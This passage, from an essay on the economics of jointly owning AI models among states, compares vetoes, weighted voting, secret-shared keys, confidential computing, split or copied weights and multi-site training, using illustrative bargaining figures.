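The earlier formula shows how much difference this makes. A member keeps ½ (1 + *b* − *a*) of each unit of value it adds, where *b* is the fraction it could use alone and *a* is the fraction its partner could use without it. Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to the value of cooperation and *x* units cost *x*²/2. A member that keeps a fraction *k* of what it adds then supplies *k* units of effort, worth *k* − *k*²/2 after costs. If both members kept everything they added, each would supply one unit, and the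 total value after costs would be 1.

Suppose also that a sole owner could realise 0.7 of each unit's value alone. De Meza and Lockwood point out that a partner's work is usually worth less to the owner after the partner leaves, but is seldom worthless.

| Illustrative figures | A keeps | B keeps | Total after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how, A is sole owner | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.864 |
| Know-how, mutual veto | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
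| Embodied effort, A is sole owner | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.628 |
| Embodied effort, mutual veto | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When the parties invest know-how, A's ownership strengthens A's incentive without changing B's, as Proposition 4 implies. When they invest embodied effort, each unit B supplies also raises what A could make without B, so B keeps only 0.15 and supplies very little. Under a mutual veto, A could not use B's work without B's consent, so B keeps half. This argument for joint ownership applies well to a model's weights, but not to the skills of the people who train it.

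This calculation assumes that the two members are equally productive, but Schmitz (2013), in *Investments in physical capital, relationship-specificity, and the property rights approach*, considers members who are not. In his example, a unit of B's effort adds 70% as much as a unit of A's. The veto is then better only if a sole owner could realise more than 68.5% of the value alone. If B's effort added less than about 58% as much as A's, sole ownership by A would always be at least as good. A small country whose linguists improve one part of a model may well fall below that threshold.

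Schmitz then lets the members choose how much a sole owner can do alone. In his example, the best arrangement is for A to own the asset but be able to realise only 34% of its value without B. The total is then about 4% higher than under a mutual veto. The members might achieve this by leaving B in charge of some component that the model needs. However, Gattai and Natale (2014), who review 24 papers in *Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, doubt that parties who cannot agree in advance on their investments would find it any easier to agree on such a limit.

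Schmitz's later paper, *Incomplete Contracts, Shared Ownership, and Investment Incentives* (2017), weakens the case for a veto even where all the effort is embodied. It distinguishes a veto from a share that its holder can still use if talks fail. Suppose A and B each own half of the asset and could each realise 0.35 of a unit's value alone. Embodied effort raises both fallbacks equally, so the investor keeps half, just as under the veto. Know-how raises only the investor's own fallback, so the investor keeps 0.675 and the total is 0.894, more than any figure in the table. Schmitz proves that suitably chosen shares always do at least as well as a mutual veto.

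A share of this kind is easy to picture for a forest or a block of flats. Half of a model's weights is useless, so the members would have to divide the model's use or income after a breakdown, and A would have to respect the division at the moment when the two are no longer cooperating. (An even chance of owning the whole asset would provide the same incentives.)

### Other arguments for a veto

Hart and Moore's investors decide only how much to invest. Cai (2003), in *A Theory of Joint Asset Ownership*, also lets them choose between specific investments, which pay off inside the partnership, and general ones, which also pay off elsewhere. Joint ownership discourages general investment because a party can do little elsewhere without its partner's consent. If the two kinds of investment are substitutes, so that doing less of one makes the other cheaper, the parties increase their specific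 investment and joint ownership is best. If they are complements, Hart and Moore's original result holds.

In an AI project, chips fit the first case, because a chip that is training A's private model cannot train the joint one at the same time. People are harder to classify, since an engineer who works on A's private model for a month has less time for the joint project but may come back with useful ideas. Cai recommends joint ownership because it discourages partners from building up alternatives. B also has reason to be wary of this argument, because a country that has closed its own programme needs more alternatives.

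Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, give a numerical example of such wasteful investment. One partner can spend 3 on an activity that adds nothing to the partnership's output of 14 but raises what he could earn elsewhere. If he alone owns the asset, his outside earnings rise to 12. He then receives 13 (12 plus half of the remaining 2), or 10 after subtracting the 3 he spent, which is more than any useful investment would bring him. The partnership's surplus is 11. Under joint ownership, his outside earnings would rise only to 4, so he doesn't make the investment, and the surplus is 14. The best possible surplus is 17, which neither sole nor joint ownership achieves in a single deal.

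Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation, because a partner who cheats loses its future benefits. If the two partners split up, one will earn 9 a year elsewhere, so cooperation is worth 8 a year more than separation, whoever owns the asset. But if they own it jointly, they must also haggle over who gets it before either can use it again, and the expense gives them another reason not to split up. Blonski and Herbold conclude that joint ownership gives the strongest incentive to cooperate if the partners are patient and haggling after a break-up is expensive, and they mention Brexit as an example of such haggling.

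An earlier model by Maija Halonen also favours joint ownership in repeated dealings, but for a different reason. Her model assumes that after one partner cheats, the partners stay together but stop cooperating. Joint ownership can then deter cheating because it makes the relationship so unproductive without cooperation. In Blonski and Herbold's example, where sole ownership leads to wasteful investment, her reasoning would favour sole ownership. The case for joint ownership therefore depends partly on whether members of an AI project would separate after a serious breach or stay together without cooperating.

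The members would certainly deal with each other repeatedly, since models soon need successors, and a break-up would be complicated. It is less certain that they would be patient, because a government that expects the next model to bring a lasting military advantage may value that model more than all later cooperation. A must also lose something in a break-up. If the weights are on A's servers and A can keep using them, only B has a reason to bargain.

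Joint ownership may also help when the parties have private information about what each could realise alone. Schmitz, in *Joint Ownership and the Holdup Problem under Asymmetric Information*, finds that it can be optimal in this case. Gattai and Natale explain that a veto over an essential asset stops either party from acting alone, so private information about that option no longer causes talks to fail.

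This works only if the alternatives depend on the joint asset, and a secret military programme would not. In an earlier example, A owned everything and thought there was a 20% chance that B's fallback was 25 instead of 5. A risked a low offer, and would have done so until that chance reached 80%. Under a mutual veto, a breakdown leaves A with 20 instead of 70, so A makes the generous offer once the chance reaches about 27%. At 20%, A still makes the low offer, and a breakdown now wastes 55 instead of 5.

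Müller and Schmitz (2016), in *Transaction costs and the property rights approach*, assume that both parties must spend something before talks can begin, for example on gathering information. Each does so only if its half of the gains from an agreement covers the cost. When A owns everything, an agreement adds 25, so B will spend at most 12.5 on preparing. Under a mutual veto, an agreement adds 75, so B will spend up to 37.5. Suppose preparation costs A 2 and B 14. If A owns everything, B does not prepare, and the parties make 75 in total without an agreement. Under a mutual veto, both prepare and reach an agreement, and they make 84 in total after these costs.

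With A's cost fixed at 2, the veto is better only if B's cost is between 12.5 and 23. If it were lower, the members would talk anyway, and if it were higher, talking would cost more than it was worth. B's cost might fall in this range if B has few specialists left and must hire outsiders to check A's technical claims. Müller and Schmitz note that joint ventures are especially common in complex research and development, where they expect bargaining to be costly. This fits their theory, although other features of these ventures might also explain it.

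Gattai and Natale describe another argument, from Stephanie Rosenkranz and Schmitz, about two researchers who use the same patent. Each can explain to the other how to use it well, but this also makes the other more productive alone. If both have a veto over the patent, neither can use what they learned without the other's consent, so both can share freely. The argument is weaker for AI because one party can apply what it learns to a different model, over which the other has no veto.

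### An experiment on joint ownership

Fairness may make joint ownership work better than a theory of selfish parties predicts. Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt (2005) tested this with students at the University of Munich in *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights*. Pairs of students shared a project, and each student chose an investment from 1 to 10. Every unit cost the investor 12 tokens and raised the project's revenue by 22 tokens. The second investor, who had also made the opening decision about ownership, saw the first investor's choice before investing.

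Joint owners split the revenue equally, so an investor got back only 11 tokens for every 12 spent. Selfish students should have invested the minimum, for a joint profit of 20. A sole owner received all the revenue and paid the other student a fixed sum. The owner should have invested 10 and the other student 1, for a joint profit of 110. On this reasoning, sole ownership should have been far more popular.

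The students mostly chose joint ownership. They played ten rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. In the sessions that began with joint ownership, the second investor kept it in 300 of 470 cases and tried to sell out in the rest. Where the second investor began as sole owner, he or she gave away half of the project in 187 of 230 cases. Joint ownership also paid better:

| Sessions that began with a sole owner | Joint ownership | Sole ownership |
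|---|---|---|
| Average total investment (maximum 20) | 15.4 | 11.3 |
| Second investor's average income, in tokens | 91.4 | 55.0 |
| First investor's average income, in tokens | 62.9 | 44.5 |

Joint owners did well because many second investors reciprocated the first investor's trust. In the sessions that began with joint ownership, each extra unit from the first investor led the second to add 0.89 of a unit on average. An extra unit cost the first investor 12 and so returned almost 21. But in 28% of cases the second investor invested only the minimum.

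Fehr and colleagues argue that the results reflect a mix of selfish and fair-minded students. If all the students had been selfish, joint ownership would have done worst, and if all had cared strongly about fairness, ownership would not have mattered. Their theory assumes that some people dislike earning more or less than their partner. Under joint ownership, a fair-minded second investor can make the incomes equal by matching the first investment. A selfish first investor who expects this has good reason to invest.

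B's position resembles the first investor's, because it closes its programme before it knows how A will behave. But B has far more at stake, since it might never rebuild its laboratory, while a student who invested 10 and met a selfish partner still ended up one token ahead. Joint ownership in the experiment meant splitting income equally, and the students had no later decisions to veto, so the results are better evidence for equal cash-flow rights than for shared control.

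### What a mutual veto would give B

When A and B each have a veto over everything, neither can use the joint assets if talks fail. A would then have 20 and B would have 5. An agreement adds 75, which they split equally, so A receives 57.5 and B receives 42.5.

| B's position (illustrative) | A owns everything | Mutual veto |
|---|---|---|
| Share B can expect in a bargain | 17.5 | 42.5 |
| What B has left if talks fail | 5 | 5 |
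| What A can make without B | 70 | 20 |
| Result of joining, compared with B's stand-alone value | −12.5 | +12.5 |
| B's share under the rival bargaining rule | 30 | 50 |

Both members now do better than they would alone, so both would join without any advance payment. This makes the veto useful when A is short of cash. If A had the money, it would rather own everything and pay B 12.5, which would leave A with 70 instead of 57.5.

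B gains only because A loses more if talks fail. B is no better off after a breakdown than it was under A's ownership. If talks fail one time in five, B receives 35 on average and A receives 50, which is A's stand-alone value. If they fail more often than that, A will stay out unless B pays it to join. If they fail more than one time in three, B should stay out too.

B also has to believe that A would respect the veto. If the weights and the compute are in A's territory and A would seize them after a breakdown, A's fallback is 70 and B is back to 17.5. If *q* is the probability that A would respect the veto, then

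*B's share = 17.5 + 25 × q*

B reaches its stand-alone value when *q* is 0.5, compared with about 0.71 when it owned only the weights, so a veto over everything can be worth having even if B trusts A less. But A has more to gain by breaking the veto. Seizing the assets would raise A's fallback by 50, compared with 35 if it ignored only B's title to the weights.

### Deadlock in an emergency

Some safety decisions, unlike disputes over licence fees, cannot wait. Suppose engineers find that the joint model is helping strangers break into hospital networks. A wants to add a filter that blocks the dangerous requests. B objects because the filter would also stop B's security staff from using the model to find flaws in those networks.

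The outcome depends on how the treaty words the veto. If both members must agree to any change, B can block the filter, and the model goes on helping the attackers. If both must agree to keep the model running, A can shut it down at once, but the hospitals lose a tool for defending themselves. B could also use this power for hold-up, by halting a safe model.

Adding members makes unanimous approval of emergency measures less likely and wrongful halts by a single member more likely. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of approving a justified emergency measure in time. Two members will both approve it 81% of the time, but ten will all approve it only 35% of the time. If any one member can halt the model, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so in a false alarm, at least one of ten members will halt it in 65% of false alarms. In practice, members would share information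 and advice, so their decisions would not be independent and the figures would be less extreme.

A time limit on halts would reduce the opportunity for hold-up. Any member might be allowed to halt the model for three days, after which the halt would lapse unless others supported it. If a halt costs A 1 a day, B could then extract at most about 3 by threatening one, provided the treaty also stops B from calling a new halt on the fourth day. Three days may be enough to examine a suspicious request, but not to retrain a model.

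### Majority rule and weighted votes

Voting lets some members act when others object. Under Hart and Moore's Proposition 7, if an asset depends on what they call a key group, the group's members should control it by simple majority, with one vote each. An asset depends on a key group when it adds nothing to the return on anyone's investment unless more than half of the group takes part.

Suppose five countries each supply a team of engineers, and a training run needs any three of the teams. Any three countries should be able to go ahead, because the other two could do nothing useful with the assets on their own. Hart and Moore suggest that this may explain why some professionals form partnerships, in which the votes go to those whose skills the asset needs. B therefore has a claim to a vote under Proposition 7 only while the project needs teams like its own. If the project later needs only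 two teams, the theory no longer supports requiring three votes, although the treaty may still guarantee B's vote.

Governments that pay different amounts often want different numbers of votes. Suppose A has 52% of the votes (as the United States would under the "Intelsat for AGI" plan), B has 33% and C has 15%. If decisions need only a simple majority, A makes every decision alone, and B and C have no control despite holding 48% of the votes.

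With a two-thirds rule, A needs the support of either B or C, and B and C cannot pass anything without A. The Shapley value can also measure voting power. If members join a coalition one at a time, each member's power is the share of possible joining orders in which their votes take the coalition past two-thirds. A's votes do so in four of the six orders, and B's and C's in one each, so their power is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B has more than twice as many votes as C but the same power, because either one's votes are enough for A to reach a two-thirds majority.

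Small changes in voting weights can greatly change each party's power. If B had 34% and C 14%, A and C together would have only 66%, just short of two-thirds. A would then need B for every decision, and C's votes would never make a difference. The one extra percentage point would triple B's power, from 1/6 to 1/2.

Suppose the joint assets add 75 to what the three members could make separately, and any group with enough votes could obtain the full 75. B's income is then its fallback of 5 plus its power multiplied by 75. With 33% of the votes, B gets 17.5, well below its stand-alone value of 30. With 34%, it gets 42.5, as much as under the two-member veto. If all three members had to agree, B would get 30.

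These are averages over all the orders in which a coalition could form. In a real dispute, A might always make a deal with C because C would accept less than B, leaving B with only its fallback.

Voting rules also affect how hard the members work. The table below shows how much of an investment's value each member keeps, again assuming that any group with enough votes can do without the rest. Such a group can use embodied effort without the investor, but can use know-how only if the investor takes part.

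| Rule (illustrative) | Embodied effort: A, B, C keep | Know-how: A, B, C keep |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, votes of 52, 33 and 15 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Two-thirds majority, same votes | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Simple majority, one vote each | 1/3 each | 2/3 each |
| Unanimity | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

The two-thirds rule weakens A's incentive to invest in know-how without strengthening anyone else's. It satisfies Proposition 4 because only A has a veto, but it breaks Proposition 3 because nobody can use the assets if A falls out with both of the others. The rule works better for embodied effort, since B and C now keep something. Giving each member one vote provides the same incentives as unanimity for embodied effort and twice the incentive for know-how. Unlike unanimity, however, it lets A and C outvote B.

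### Equal shares in joint ventures

Companies often choose equal shares. Hauswald and Hege (2011), in *Ownership and Control in Joint Ventures*, studied 1,248 American joint ventures announced between 1985 and 2000. The parent companies' shareholdings clustered around 50–50 and 50% plus one share. In Hauswald and Hege's model, a majority owner can use its residual control to extract benefits for itself, so the partners' incentives to contribute change abruptly at 50%.

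A later version of *Ownership and Control in Joint Ventures* reports that parent companies prefer equal shareholdings more strongly when one of them could extract more value by itself, or when the venture has spillovers that benefit a particular parent. Equal shares are less attractive when the parents contribute complementary resources. In an AI project, a member with the weights could extract a great deal of value and use what it learned in its own models, which favours equal shares. But if one member supplies the data centres and another supplies the researchers, their resources are complementary, which favours one-sided control.

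Many joint ventures are not equally owned. Schmitz cites a study by Desai and colleagues of foreign affiliates that American companies partly owned in 1994. The American stake was between 40% and 60% in only 41% of cases. Equal ownership is also not always the most productive arrangement. *The Control and Performance of Joint Ventures* finds that contractual provisions improve a venture's performance when one partner accepts a minority position on the board.

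A company that accepts a minority position usually still has its own business and a court to enforce the provisions, but B might have neither. If A and B decided by simple majority, B would have a veto with 50% of the votes and would receive a share of 42.5 in the illustrative example. With 49%, it would receive 17.5.

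## Distributed ownership of parts, copies and sites

A member that loses a vote still has whatever it physically holds. Distributed ownership relies on this, but the term covers three very different arrangements. Each member might hold one part of the model that is useless without the other parts. Each might hold a complete copy of the weights. Or the members might build data centres on several members' territory, with or without the weights inside them. A treaty that promised B "distributed ownership" could therefore give it a veto, a working model or a data centre without the weights.

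### Parts that are useless alone

Hart and Moore divide the yacht into a galley and a hull to show what happens when different people own the parts. Neither part is any use without the other. The chef, the skipper and the tycoon can each make an investment worth 240. Other customers can use the yacht too, so nobody needs the tycoon in particular.

If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each needs the other's agreement to use his own investment, so each keeps half of the 240. The tycoon needs both and keeps only a third. If the chef owns both pieces, he needs nobody and keeps everything. The skipper is no worse off, since he needed the chef anyway, and the tycoon now needs the agreement of one owner instead of two.

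| Who owns the yacht | Chef keeps | Skipper keeps | Tycoon keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef owns the galley, skipper owns the hull | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Chef owns both | 240 | 120 | 120 |

Under Proposition 8, which generalises the example, assets that are unproductive unless used together should have the same owner. In the proof, the galley goes to whoever controls the hull. Any group with the hull can then use its skills, so its members have more reason to invest. A group that loses the galley is no worse off, because the galley was useless to it without the hull.

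The same reasoning counts against splitting a model into parts. If A holds half of the layers and B holds the other half, neither can run the model without the other, so the split amounts to a mutual veto. The members' shares are again 57.5 and 42.5. Like any mutual veto, the split can still be worthwhile when most of the effort stays in the weights.

Splitting the model differs from a treaty veto in how it is enforced. B's share under a treaty veto was 17.5 + 25 × *q*, where *q* is the probability that A would respect the veto after a breakdown. If B's half of the model is in a vault in B's capital, A cannot run the model simply by ignoring the treaty, so *q* is close to 1. But this works only if the members can use the model without A ever getting hold of B's half.

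### Sharing a secret

Cutting the weights into ten pieces for ten members would be fragile, since one lost piece would disable the model. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a better method. It starts with eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet, but no five can. This would take 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, so Shamir proposed an arithmetic method instead.

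Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of the three members A, B and C should be able to recover it. The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. A trusted dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and takes the line 7 + 3*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means counting round a clock with eleven hours numbered 0 to 10, so that 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. The dealer gives each member the height of the line at a different point:

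| Member | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

If A and B combine their shares, they can see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. The slope is therefore −8, which is 3 on this clock, and going back one step from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. B and C can do the same. Their shares also differ by 3, and going back two steps from B's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 on this clock.

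B alone learns nothing about the secret. It knows that the line has height 2 at *x* = 2, but exactly one such line exists for each of the eleven possible secrets, so all eleven remain equally likely.

Members of an AI project could encrypt the weights and use secret sharing only for the short decryption key, rather than for hundreds of gigabytes of weights. They could also choose how many members must cooperate to recover the key. If all three shares are necessary, every member has a veto. If any two are enough, then whenever the three members split into two sides, exactly one side can recover the key, which is the arrangement recommended in Hart and Moore's Proposition 3. Secret sharing can therefore implement majority rule without a court.

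The protection lasts only until somebody uses the secret. To run the model, the members have to combine their shares, decrypt the weights and load them onto chips, and whoever controls those chips may keep the weights. If the chips are A's, B's share of the key gives it a say over the first use but perhaps not over later ones. A can then run the model alone, so its fallback returns to 70 and B is back to 17.5.

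### Chips that hide the weights from their owner

Confidential computing is an attempt to close this gap. The processor and the AI chips keep the weights encrypted in a protected area that the machine's operating system cannot read. Before releasing a key, a remote party can request from the hardware a signed record of the software it has loaded, a step known as attestation. B could therefore release its share of the key only to a machine running software both members had approved. A would own and power the machine but could not copy the weights out.

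Confidential computing now slows AI work only modestly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-configured software, answering users' requests was about 1–3% slower and training was 10–13% slower. Ordinary software could lose 30–40%, mostly for avoidable reasons.

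These figures come from Confidential.ai, a company in the business, and measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security without testing it. They also left out traffic between machines, so their training figure is weak evidence about a frontier run, which needs many thousands of chips in constant communication.

For B, the security is the harder problem. A would have the chips in its own building for years and could have a national intelligence agency examine them. The signed record also depends on trust in the manufacturer, and the test used hardware from Intel and Nvidia, which are both American companies. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), before rival states could all trust one data centre, they would have to be confident that none of the many companies in the supply chain had built in a weakness, which might take years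 of joint work. Open-source processors would be easier to inspect, but they are far slower than the best AI chips. However, several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips were suspect.

Confidential computing can also work against a member in B's position. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype, built with the company Mithril Security, that lets a model's owner lease the model to a borrower the owner does not trust. The model runs on the borrower's machines, but the borrower cannot read the weights or remove the owner's off-switch. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and was not ready for use. The institute suggested that the United States could one day lease models to its allies on these terms. An ally would then have a model in its own data centre but almost no fallback in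 a dispute, because the owner could switch the model off.

### Training a model that nobody holds

Another approach never assembles the weights. A large model consists of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Developers can give each participant a few consecutive layers, so that a request travels from one participant to another and nobody needs the whole model. However, a participant might collect every part by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under different names.

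*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by continually changing the parts. In a much simplified version, one participant multiplies its results by 5 and the next divides them by 5 before using them, so the model's answers stay the same. Later, they also multiply and divide by 3. Anyone who saved the first participant's part before the second change and the next participant's part after it has two parts that don't fit together, because a factor of 3 is missing. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the participants discard each matrix after use.

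The method worked well on small models. Ten thousand such changes barely affected the performance of a model with about a billion weights, and making a change every 30 seconds slowed its answers by about 3%. Long and colleagues also simulated a theft by combining parts saved at different times. Retraining the combined model until it worked took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

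That is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but less of one for a government. It also falls short of the original aim, since *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) defined such models as ones that nobody could extract for less than the full cost of training.

Long and colleagues simulated everything on single machines, and their case for security rests on two assumptions: most participants are honest, and each supplies only a small fraction of the computing power. A joint project between a few states breaks the second assumption. If A has 80% of the chips and the system allots the layers at random, A may hold every part at the same moment and be able to fit them together. The members could instead fix the allocation so that certain layers never left B's territory, but every request would then have to cross the border.

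The method also makes a model harder to supervise, because nobody can inspect the complete weights or disable them. Long and colleagues keep several replicas of each part so that the model survives if a participant drops out. Those replicas also stop any one participant from shutting the model down. Without them, the members would have a mutual veto again.

### Complete copies

A much simpler solution is to give every member all the weights. The Grossman–Hart–Moore theory offers little guidance on this because one of its basic rules excludes it. In Hart and Moore's model, whenever the parties split into two camps, at most one camp controls each asset. This is true of a yacht, but if A and B each have a copy of the weights and split, both camps control the same asset.

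The model extends fairly easily to copies, though the results below use illustrative figures and are not Hart and Moore's own. A member still keeps ½ (1 + *b* − *a*) of each unit it adds, where *b* is the share of the unit it could use alone and *a* is the share its partner could use alone. Assume that, after a split, the holder of a copy could realise half of each unit's value. As before, *x* units of effort cost *x*²/2.

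If the members invest in know-how, each can take its skill and its copy away, so *b* is 0.5. Its partner cannot use the skill, so *a* is zero. Each member keeps 0.75 and supplies 0.75 units of effort. The total after costs is

*2 × (0.75 − 0.75²/2) = 0.938*

This is higher than under A's ownership (0.864) or a mutual veto (0.75). Copies do better because B gains an alternative while A keeps its own. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed figure of one half, since copies beat A's ownership as long as each holder could realise more than about 26% of the value alone.

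If the effort is embodied in the weights, both copies contain it. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and cancel out, so each member keeps half, and the total is

*2 × (0.5 − 0.5²/2) = 0.75*

When both members hold copies, the result is 0.75, the same as under a veto and better than under A's ownership (0.628). This holds whether a copy holder can realise 10% or 90% of the value alone, because improving the shared weights strengthens both members equally.

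However, members with copies can also improve them privately. If B's linguists add their work to the shared weights before B has agreed a price, B keeps half of the value. If they add it only to B's copy, A cannot use it, and B can expect three-quarters of the value when it sells the improvement to the project. Copies therefore give every member a reason to delay sharing. The members could end up with several private versions of the model and put little work into the joint one.

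### What copies cost

Owners of separate copies also compete with each other. When A owns everything, it can make 70 alone. If B has a copy, B can offer the model to the same foreign customers or use it to improve its army, so A's fallback might drop to 60. B's fallback might rise from 5 to 25, because it can run the model on rented chips. With these illustrative figures, an agreement adds 15 to the combined fallbacks of 85. If A and B split that gain equally, B gets 25 + 7.5 = 32.5 and A gets 60 + 7.5 = 67.5.

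Both members do better than their stand-alone values of 50 and 30, so neither needs an advance payment. A breakdown is also much less destructive, since the members would still make 85 between them, compared with 25 under a veto. A military rivalry could change this if A's government thought that every gain to B's army was a loss to its own, because A's fallback might then drop by more than B's rose.

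Each copy of the weights is another place to steal them from. If each data centre has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, and the risks are independent, ten data centres have about a 40% chance of at least one theft. The members with the weakest security may also have too little reason to improve it. If a theft harms ten members equally, the member whose security failed bears only a tenth of the total loss.

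Keeping the weights in one place would not stop all copying, because an outsider can train its own model on another model's answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, examines this practice, called adversarial distillation. In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill against it. Stealing the weights is still worse, because the thief gets the model itself and can remove its safeguards.

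The most serious drawback of distributing copies is probably that no one can shut them all down. A sole owner can switch off a dangerous model at once, but if ten governments hold copies, all ten have to switch theirs off, and each may suspect that another has kept its copy running. Any one of them could also publish the weights.

The members could regain the ability to halt a dangerous model by encrypting each copy and splitting the key, but B would then lose the independence it wanted from having a copy. If A can stop B's copy in an emergency, A can also threaten to stop it in a dispute about money. Neither a better-drafted agreement nor better technology will remove this conflict between B's independence and the group's ability to halt the model.

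### A copy or a veto?

If the members are certain to reach agreement, B should prefer a veto, which gives it 42.5 instead of 32.5. If talks fail, B has 25 with a copy and only 5 with a veto. Let *p* be the probability that they fail. B's average return is then

*with a copy: 32.5 × (1 − p) + 25 × p = 32.5 − 7.5p*

*with a veto: 42.5 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 42.5 − 37.5p*

The veto is better for B if 10 is greater than 30*p*, that is, if the chance of a breakdown is below one third. Under the rival bargaining rule, B's share would be 40 with a copy and 50 with a veto, and the threshold is again one third.

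| Chance that talks fail (illustrative) | B's average: copy | B's average: veto | A's average: copies | A's average: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 31 | 35 | 66 | 50 |
| 1 in 3 | 30 | 30 | 65 | 45 |
| 1 in 2 | 28.75 | 23.75 | 63.75 | 38.75 |

With these figures, both arrangements happen to give B exactly 30, its stand-alone value, at the threshold. When a breakdown is more likely than that, B should not join under either arrangement unless A pays it to, and when a breakdown is less likely, the veto gives B more. If B considers only average payoffs, it would therefore never choose a copy over a veto that A would also accept.

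However, A will accept a veto without payment only if the chance of a breakdown is at most one in five. Above that, B has to pay A, and above about 27% no payment would help, because the two members together would average less than the 80 they could make separately. With copies, their combined average never falls below 85, so A can always afford to make up B's shortfall.

The comparison also assumes that A would respect the veto. Even if talks never fail, a treaty veto is worth more to B than a copy only when 17.5 + 25 × *q* exceeds 32.5, so *q* must be above 0.6. If talks fail one time in five, *q* must be above 0.8. Once B has received a copy in its own data centre, the value of that copy does not depend on A's good behaviour in this way.

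A country that has closed its laboratory and moved its hospitals onto the joint model might also reasonably accept 10 less in the good case to get 25 instead of 5 in the bad case.

### Data centres in several countries

Placing the data centres in several members' territory does not by itself give anyone a part or a copy. Suppose B hosts some of the project's chips but has no right to the weights. If talks fail, B can shut down its site and rent out the chips, which might lower A's fallback from 70 to 60 and raise B's from 5 to 10. B's share would then be 25, up from 17.5 but still below 30.

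Until recently, developers had to train the largest models at a single site. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examine whether Europe could now train a frontier model across borders. They find that this would make electricity easier to obtain, since grid companies are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one very large one, and the requests can go through different national queues at the same time. It would also make political support easier to win, because more countries would get a data centre.

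Pooling would let Europe use its chips for one large run instead of leaving them in clusters that are each too small, but it would not provide more chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 H100s in operation at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. If all confirmed and likely capacity is built, Europe would have about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million.

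The method that makes this practical also affects who holds the weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. Each site periodically sends its changes to a central synchroniser, which merges them and returns the updated weights one fragment at a time. Sites do not wait for each other. The synchroniser needs only a minimum number of them to respond, and a site that drops out can catch up later.

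*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. In tests with Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Twelve billion weights is small by frontier standards, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey caution that nobody has yet shown the newer techniques working at the scale of the largest models.

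Under this design, each site needs the current weights to take part in the training, so A cannot use B's chips without giving B a copy, unless confidential computing hides the weights from B's own engineers. If the model is instead split by layers, each site holds only a part. The engineers' choice between the two methods therefore decides whether the members get copies or something like a veto, and they may well choose based on speed before diplomats have considered the question.

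The minimum number of sites works like a voting rule. With five sites and a minimum of three, any three can continue the run without the other two, so no single site can stop it. But whoever operates the synchroniser can refuse a site's changes or stop sending it new weights.

The merging formula also gives large sites disproportionate weight. It weights each site's changes by the amount of text the site has processed, multiplied by the amount it processes per training step. If A's site processes four times as much text as B's in the same number of steps, A's changes get sixteen times the weight. Google's engineers chose the formula to merge fast and slow machines sensibly. In a joint project, it would give B about 6% of the influence on each merge, even though B processed a fifth of the text.

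*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes where the chips are from who coordinates the training run. OpenAI coordinated GPT-4.5's training across many sites, whereas many independent contributors trained INTELLECT-1. Google's experiment was like GPT-4.5's training in that one company coordinated it. All its sites had the same owner and were under the same government, so nobody had to worry that the operators of one site would leave and take the weights.

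### Project Tapestry

In 2026 the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, began *Project Tapestry*, which spans independent organisations. Partners train a shared base model while keeping their own data and computers, and each may build a version of the model that it fully owns. On the project's technical site, the Alliance also promises "the right to exit" and the ability to operate independently. This is close to what B would want, since it combines ownership of copies and sites with a right to leave.

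The first trial ended on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, without moving their training data. When a site lost contact, the others kept training with the latest update they had.

With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse, so the partners cannot work apart for long without losing some of the benefit of working together. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. A larger member's copy of a joint model may therefore learn little from a smaller member's contributions.

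A partner that keeps its data at home has some leverage over future training, much as Britain's ore gave it leverage after the war, but the weights retain what the model has already learned. The trial also involved no governments with opposing military interests. The AI Alliance plans a frontier-scale effort for the summer of 2027 or later, if it can find enough computing power, data and money. Its plan combines contributions from everywhere with "centralized technical integration", so the partners will still have to decide who runs the centre.

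### A copy without updates

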